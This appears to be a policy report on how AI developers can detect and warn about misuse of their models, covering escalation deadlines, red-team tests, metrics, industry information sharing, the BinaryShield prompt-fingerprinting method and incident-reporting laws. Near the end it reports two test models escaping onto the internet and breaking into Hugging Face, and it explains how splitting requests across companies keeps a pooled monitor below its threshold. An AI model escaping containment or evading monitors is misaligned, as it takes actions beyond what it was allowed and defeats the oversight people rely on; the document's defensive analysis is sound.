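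The evidence is strongest for listening to people who sincerely disagree. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups with a real dissenter chose less one-sided information. The experiment didn't test giving people a way to go around their manager, and two past cases suggest that this may achieve little on its own. The sergeant in Unit 8200, who reached senior officers in 2023, and Allen, who had access to the top of the government in 1990, were both right but didn't change the decision.

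Managers will object that investigators could use the route to escape ordinary criticism. Manosevitz's worry about selective evidence applies here too. Stating a probability helps, because staff can score it later. If someone sends twelve warnings in a year at 70% and only one proves correct, their colleagues will know to give the next one less weight. The route should still be open to that person, since the next warning may be an important one.

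### Make one person answer by a deadline

In October 1990, American intelligence agencies forecast that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two. *CIA Support to Policymakers*, by Treverton and Miles, recounts that the forecast was blunt and largely correct, but policymakers ignored it.

The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* offers one explanation for such cases. A leader who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong suffers visible consequences, while one who ignores a warning that turns out to be right shares the blame with predecessors, colleagues and the institution. Doing nothing is therefore safer for the leader, even when it is worse for everyone else.

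Experiments on bystanders suggest a related problem. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The subjects were students in a laboratory, but executives who receive a warning through a mailing list can also each assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

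Every warning should therefore go to one named person with the authority to act, and a deadline that depends on how fast the pattern is growing. It should also be a document of its own. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewing a collection of 16 case studies, notes that its contributors often recommended separate warnings over ones buried in routine reports. The named person would choose between three answers:

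- Act, and say what will happen by when.
- Ask for specific further evidence, and set a new date.
- Decline, and give the reason.

If the deadline passes, the warning goes automatically to that person's boss.

A deadline can also produce a hasty "no", which is the easiest answer to write. Requiring a reason makes that slightly harder, and the record lets a later reviewer tell whether the person weighed the warning or dismissed it for convenience. Some overworked executives will still write something plausible without weighing the warning. Case history and the bystander experiments support naming one person to answer. The 1992 memo is a precedent for the deadline, but without results from it, the case for a deadline rests mostly on reasoning.

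### Agree on responses before the alarm

Deciding what to do about a new threat takes time, and people are worst at it when they are busy and a product launch is two days away. They can do part of the work in advance.

Proctor's review describes an encouraging case in which Norwegian officials received a general warning that hostile states might acquire sensitive technology by buying companies, and the government created legal powers to deal with that threat. When a firm with Russian connections later tried to buy Bergen, an engine maker, officials received a specific warning and could use those powers. Without the general warning, they might have had no legal power to act on the specific one.

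A developer can plan responses even to misuse that nobody has imagined, because the possible responses vary much less than the threats. Whatever the misuse turns out to be, the developer will probably want to log more, limit a feature for new accounts, apply newer safeguards to an older model, retrain a classifier, or ban people. The legal, product and safety teams can agree beforehand who may order each response, how probable the misuse must be, and how long the response may last.

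Davis wanted decision-makers involved even earlier, in choosing which threats to study and which indicators to watch, so that they would recognise some of their own thinking in the warning. Davis admitted that they may bend the analysis to suit their policies. At a developer, a product head might steer the staff away from the product that earns the most. It seems safer to let product heads add subjects for study but not remove them.

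Temporary measures should end automatically after a week or two unless somebody renews them. Otherwise the company will accumulate restrictions whose purpose no one remembers, and product heads will resist the next one. The support for advance agreement rests mostly on reasoning, because the Bergen case is a single success that somebody chose to write about.

### Measuring the work

A warning team needs to know whether it is improving, and public health agencies have more practice at this than AI developers. In 2021 Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* that countries should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete an early response within seven more. Because each step has its own target, officials can see which one is causing the delay. A misuse team could use its dates of detection, delivery and decision in the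 same way, though it would have to work out its own targets.

Polio programmes check whether doctors are looking for the disease by counting cases of sudden paralysis in children. Other conditions also cause such paralysis at a fairly steady rate, so a district's doctors should find at least one case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, even if there is no polio. If they report none, they probably aren't looking. Similarly, a misuse team that examines a product with millions of users should regularly find strange activity that turns out to be innocent. Finding none in a quarter suggests that the team isn't looking hard enough. Nobody knows how often innocent oddities occur, however, so each team would have to learn what is normal for its own products.

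Four measures would cover most of the work, but people can improve each of them without improving the warning.

| Measure | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Call an old pattern a new variant, so that the clock starts later | Someone outside the team sets the start date |
| Share of new patterns that outsiders found first | Log many trivial patterns, or discourage outside reports | Count only patterns above an agreed level of harm, and track how many reports arrive |
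| Share of warnings answered on time | Reply "noted", or set generous deadlines | Read a random sample of the replies |
| False alarms for each true one | Warn only about near-certainties | Compare with the log of harms that nobody warned about |

Suppose a team confirms 20 new patterns in a year, and outsiders found eight of them first, a share of 40%. If the next year's results are the same except that the team also logs 20 trivial patterns of its own, the share falls to 20% though nothing has improved. The share may also rise because of good work, since a team that builds better contacts with banks will receive more tips.

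A developer should expect some false alarms, because under the earlier decision rule several are acceptable for each true one when a miss would do much more harm. A team with only one false alarm for each true one may be keeping quiet about threats it ought to mention. The developer should also count separately the warnings that led to action before anyone could tell whether the threat was real, since counting them as false would penalise success.

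None of these measures includes the patterns that nobody found. A developer can estimate how many it misses by planting test patterns and counting how many its analysts find. Airports test their screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and with undercover testers who try to carry banned items through security. In 2015 American testers got such items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results that ABC News reported.

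A developer's red team could create a few dozen fake accounts that act out a harmless but peculiar scheme, without telling the investigators. It would then count the days until somebody notices, until a warning reaches a named person, and until that person answers, which are the three points where warning can fail. One senior executive has to know about the exercise, to stop the company from changing a real product in response to a fake threat.

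Red-team results will tend to overstate how well the team finds real threats. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Investigators who know that tests are frequent will look harder than they would for a real threat that comes once a year. A small number of tests can also mislead, because a team that notices only half of such schemes still has a 6% chance of finding all four that the red team plants in a year. And the testers can make the company look good by planting something easy, so somebody else should choose the schemes.

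### One pattern, two arrangements

Suppose criminals use an AI model to conduct fake job interviews and collect the applicants' identity documents. They begin on 4 January 2027 with ten accounts, and the number doubles every two weeks. On 1 February, the developer's clustering tool puts 40 of the accounts into a group labelled "recruitment help". A new classifier takes three weeks to train.

The first hypothetical developer has separate harm teams, a long queue and no warning staff. A fraud investigator reads the label on 1 February, sees no complaints from victims and closes the case. A week later, a cyber investigator bans six accounts for copying company websites, unaware that four of them belong to the same group. On 1 March, the fraud investigator sees the group again, four times as large, and tells the line manager, who wants to see a victim before acting. A bank identifies some victims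 on 29 March. The team then understands the pattern and, on 12 April, sends a warning to a mailing list of eleven managers, none of whom replies. On 10 May, after a newspaper story, the head of the product orders a new classifier.

A better-organised developer starts with the same group on the same day. The investigator who is off the queue that month reads some of the conversations and logs them as odd. The six bans go into the same log on 8 February, and two days later the warning staff notice that they overlap with the group. Perhaps one in 20 odd groups turns out to be misuse. If such an overlap is eight times as likely for a group that is misuse as for one that isn't, the chance of misuse rises from 5% to about 30%.

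The fraud manager still prefers to wait for a victim, so on 12 February the investigator uses the dissent route. The staff send the warning to the responsible product head, who has a week to answer. Under the invented costs used earlier, a 30% chance of serious fraud is slightly too low for a ban, but the company has already agreed that 25% justifies milder steps. On 19 February the product head stops new accounts from requesting identity documents in automated interviews, orders the classifier and has someone ask a bank to check for victims. The bank finds some on 26 February, and the company bans the accounts.

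| | Weak arrangement | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool groups the accounts | 1 February (40 accounts) | 1 February (40 accounts) |
| Team is sure of the pattern | 29 March (640) | 26 February (about 140) |
| Someone with authority decides | 10 May (5,120) | 19 February (about 100) |
| New classifier is ready | 31 May (about 14,500) | 12 March (about 280) |

The account numbers understate the benefit of the restriction and the bans because they leave out anything that slows the criminals down before the classifier is ready. They are also based on the assumption that the scheme would have kept doubling until the end of May, which exaggerates the benefit.

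The better arrangement brings the decision forward by 80 days. Recognising the pattern sooner accounts for 31 of those days. The other 49 come from the product head deciding a week before the team is sure, rather than six weeks after, as in the weak arrangement. A developer that measured only time to detection would miss most of the improvement.

The example would look less impressive if the bank had found nothing, and seven in ten warnings given at a 30% chance of misuse will end that way. The product head would then lift the restriction on 26 February, after honest recruiters had lost a feature for a week and engineers had worked for a week on a classifier that nobody needs. Product heads need to know that this is the usual result under the better arrangement before they agree to it.

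## What should developers share with each other and with governments?

The criminals in that example used a single company's model. They could instead have used one developer's model to write the interview questions, a second's to build websites for the fake employers, and a third's to answer applicants' emails. Each developer would then have seen part of what looked like an ordinary recruitment business, and even the better-organised developer might not have found enough to act on.

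The pooled monitor that Brown and colleagues built would have the same problem. In the earlier example, five related requests each scored 0.5, and their total of 2.5 passed the threshold of 2. If two of the requests go to one company, two to another and one to a third, the totals are 1, 1 and 0.5. None of these passes the threshold, so nobody reviews the requests.

This can happen inside one company too. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) explains that organisations such as Microsoft run separate AI services whose privacy rules stop them from exchanging users' prompts, so an attack that one service has caught may go unnoticed in another for months.

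Tips between companies, such as the one that OpenAI gave Anthropic, sometimes fill the gap.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

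- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or to act autonomously.

These definitions suit attacks on models better than misuse of them. Of the 44 operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, 26 involved influence, surveillance, conventional weapons or fraud, and the Forum's examples include none of these. A member could pass on a jailbreak that a fraudster used, but a warning that fraudsters have started running fake job interviews has no obvious category.

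The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the information goes to people who can use it. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. This should reassure a company that its rivals won't use a report about a new capability to improve their products, though compliance would be hard to prove.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The update doesn't disclose how many items members shared or how quickly, so outsiders can't tell whether any arrived in time to prevent misuse.

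The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of the most capable models. The pilot matters because offenders can move to a company that isn't in the group. The Future of Life Institute, which compares developers' safety practices, found no public evidence that Elon Musk's xAI systematically shares incident data with industry partners.

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a Nvidia-led group of more than 120 organisations, proposed a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes a security director who expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes them. The proposal mainly responds to AI agents that misbehave, but reports of misuse that a company catches early would be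 valuable for the same reason.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
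| Between whom | Companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | The company's own teams and whoever the incident affects |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |

The Forum thinks sharing near misses and early signs should generally be voluntary. Most warnings, as opposed to reports of harm already done, would therefore be optional.

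The Forum gives two reasons for keeping the duty to report to governments narrow. A broad duty would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and if telling another company about a problem created a duty to report it to the government, companies would tell each other less. Both reasons are sensible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty.

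The Forum also points out that requiring companies to report doesn't give the recipient any capacity to respond. A government office with three staff and no power to act would have the same problem as the mailing list that nobody answered.

### Why copying brought rivals together

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three rivals had begun using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models by distillation without permission. Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese laboratories of using this method that February.

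Self-interest probably explains much of this. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a romance scam, most of the benefit goes to strangers, whereas a warning about copying helps a fellow victim that may soon have a warning to give in return. Copying is also less embarrassing to discuss, because a company that admits criminals used its model sounds careless, while one that complains of copying implies that its model is worth stealing. And copying through fraudulent accounts fits the Forum's definition of a threat fairly well.

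But self-interest of this kind can't be the whole explanation. The members had agreed a year earlier to share information about biological and cyber risks, whose victims would mostly be members of the public. (A biological attack planned with a member's model would hurt that company too, of course.)

Developers have less incentive to cooperate against fraud and surveillance, because they aren't the main victims and a disaster is unlikely to threaten their survival. They may therefore need outside pressure, perhaps from banks that have to refund fraud victims.

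### Comparing prompts without exchanging them

A developer that wants to ask others whether they have seen a particular prompt may not be allowed to show it to them. BinaryShield, which Gill and colleagues built at Microsoft, sends a fingerprint of the prompt instead. They designed it for separate services within one organisation, and for prompt injection, by which they mean any prompt written to make a model break its rules.

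1. Software removes names, account numbers and other personal details from a suspicious prompt.
2. A model turns the remaining text into an embedding, for example a list of 768 numbers.
3. Software replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random and sends the result to the other services.
5. Each service compares the fingerprint with those of its own past prompts by counting how many bits differ.

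The chance of flipping a bit is 1/(e^α + 1), where the designer chooses α. Most of the tests used α = 2, which flips about 12% of bits. Two copies of the same prompt, each with its own random flips, then differ in about 161 of 768 bits on average (2 × 0.119 × 0.881 × 768). Two random fingerprints differ in about 384, so it is easy to tell a match from a coincidence.

Gill and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase known attacks, matched each attack with its paraphrase, and mixed these pairs with an equal number of unrelated harmless pairs. BinaryShield found 95% of the matching pairs, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct. SimHash, an older method that depends more on wording, found 80%, and 75% of its reported matches were correct.

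However, attacks make up less than half of real logs. These results imply that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, comparing one attack with 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches.

Ranking the past prompts by similarity and reading only the closest few works better. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, mostly real and harmless conversations, the closest match was the right one 79.2% of the time, and the right one was among the closest five 92.9% of the time. Comparing full embeddings, with no privacy protection, raised these rates to 85.3% and 96.5%. But every attack in this test had a match in the collection. A service that has never seen the attack will still get five closest prompts, and someone will have to read them to find out that they are irrelevant.

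The mathematical privacy guarantee is very weak at this setting. If two prompts produce bits that differ in k places before the random flips, a fingerprint can be up to e^(αk) times as likely to come from one as from the other. For two unrelated prompts, with k around 384, that factor is e^768, compared with 1.65 at the strict setting in the earlier example of five scammers. In practice, users' privacy depends on how hard it is to reconstruct text from the bits, which Gill and colleagues did not test. More flipping would improve privacy, but in a collection of 50,000 prompts it cut the share of correct closest matches to 44% at α = 1 and to zero at α = 0.1.

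BinaryShield could still spread a warning quickly once one service has recognised an attack. It would be less useful against the fake recruiters, because their requests for polite emails would have fingerprints much like those of honest recruiters' requests.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, but the definitions mostly cover harm that has already happened.

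| | What developers must report | Deadline | Does it cover misuse before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Generally no |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but officials may add reporting rules |

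Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category might cover some surveillance before anyone is physically hurt. The deadlines for reporting these incidents come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports and research and give outsiders a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, and a warning team needs to do both anyway.

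California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the other from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The fourth doesn't require harm, but it applies when a model deceives its developer, not when a person misuses a model.

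The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident, even after it happened. It killed or injured about 33 people, and the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT don't resemble any of the listed conduct. The 24-hour rule doesn't help with early warning either, because it applies only to events that already qualify.

The reporting threshold is high. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said this did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself and then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). That change would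 cover similar escapes but not customers who misuse a finished model.

New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) uses the same definition of an incident. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

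China's rules go further in one respect. The Future of Life Institute notes that they require providers to report both unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. But the rules serve the state's control of information, and a broad duty to report users can do a lot of harm when the government is looking for dissidents.

Officials could avoid that with a narrower duty, requiring developers to submit confidential summaries of new misuse patterns without users' names. California already requires large developers to send the state a similar summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York's office may be able to add such a duty without a new law, since it can consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

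### What sharing can cost

Sharing can spread private information about innocent people. In the earlier example, two reviews left 810 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If a company passed on all those names and two other companies also banned them, about 1,000 innocent people would each lose access to three services instead of one. With the invented figures used earlier, tripling the harm of a mistaken ban raises the threshold for a ban from 33% to about 60%, unless the ban also prevents harm on the other services. A company should therefore be more certain before sharing a name than before banning an account, and should have some reason to think the person uses the other service.

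Competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly refusing to serve a customer, is another obstacle. American authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. But they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute focused on national security. FDD thinks this exception has made AI companies cautious about sharing, because evidence of copying can include a lot of user data.

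FDD wants the authorities to update their advice and Congress to explicitly protect such sharing. The Forum says its arrangements comply with competition law, so narrow exchanges already seem possible.

The US government could also act as a go-between. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with the government, but in February 2026 a senior official said there was no timeline for it. In July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre.

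Sharing can also reveal to offenders how a company caught them. Suppose each organisation that receives a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 11%, and with 120 it is about 91%. Companies should therefore describe what offenders do to a large exchange, but share how they detected them only with a small group.

Finally, sharing warnings can spread one company's mistake to others. If three companies each have a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless customer, and their errors are independent, all three will do so one time in a million. If two of them trust the first without checking, all three will be wrong 1% of the time, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. Each warning should name the company that first saw the activity and describe its evidence, and recipients should check their own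 records before banning anyone.

### What to send, and to whom

These costs depend mostly on what a company shares, so different information should go to different recipients.

| What the team has | Who should receive it | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| A possible new method of misuse | Other developers' threat intelligence teams | A short description and a probability, without names or conversations |
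| Accounts that are very probably part of an operation | Developers whose services the same actor seems to use | Account details and the evidence for the link |
| A worrying trend, such as a surge in questions about toxins | The government body responsible for that risk | Numbers and examples that identify nobody |
| An incident that meets a legal definition | The authority named in the law | Whatever the law requires |

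Descriptions of possible new methods deserve the most attention because they are easy to share and no law requires companies to share them. A company that sees a 30% chance of misuse might hesitate to tell a rival anything about its customers. But it can warn the rival that fake recruiters may be collecting identity documents without exposing anyone, and this gives the rival's investigators something specific to look for. They can then judge from their own evidence.

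Recipients of a warning should reply within a week or so, saying whether they already knew about the activity, found something new, or looked and found nothing. The sender can use the replies to judge whether its warnings are worth other people's time.
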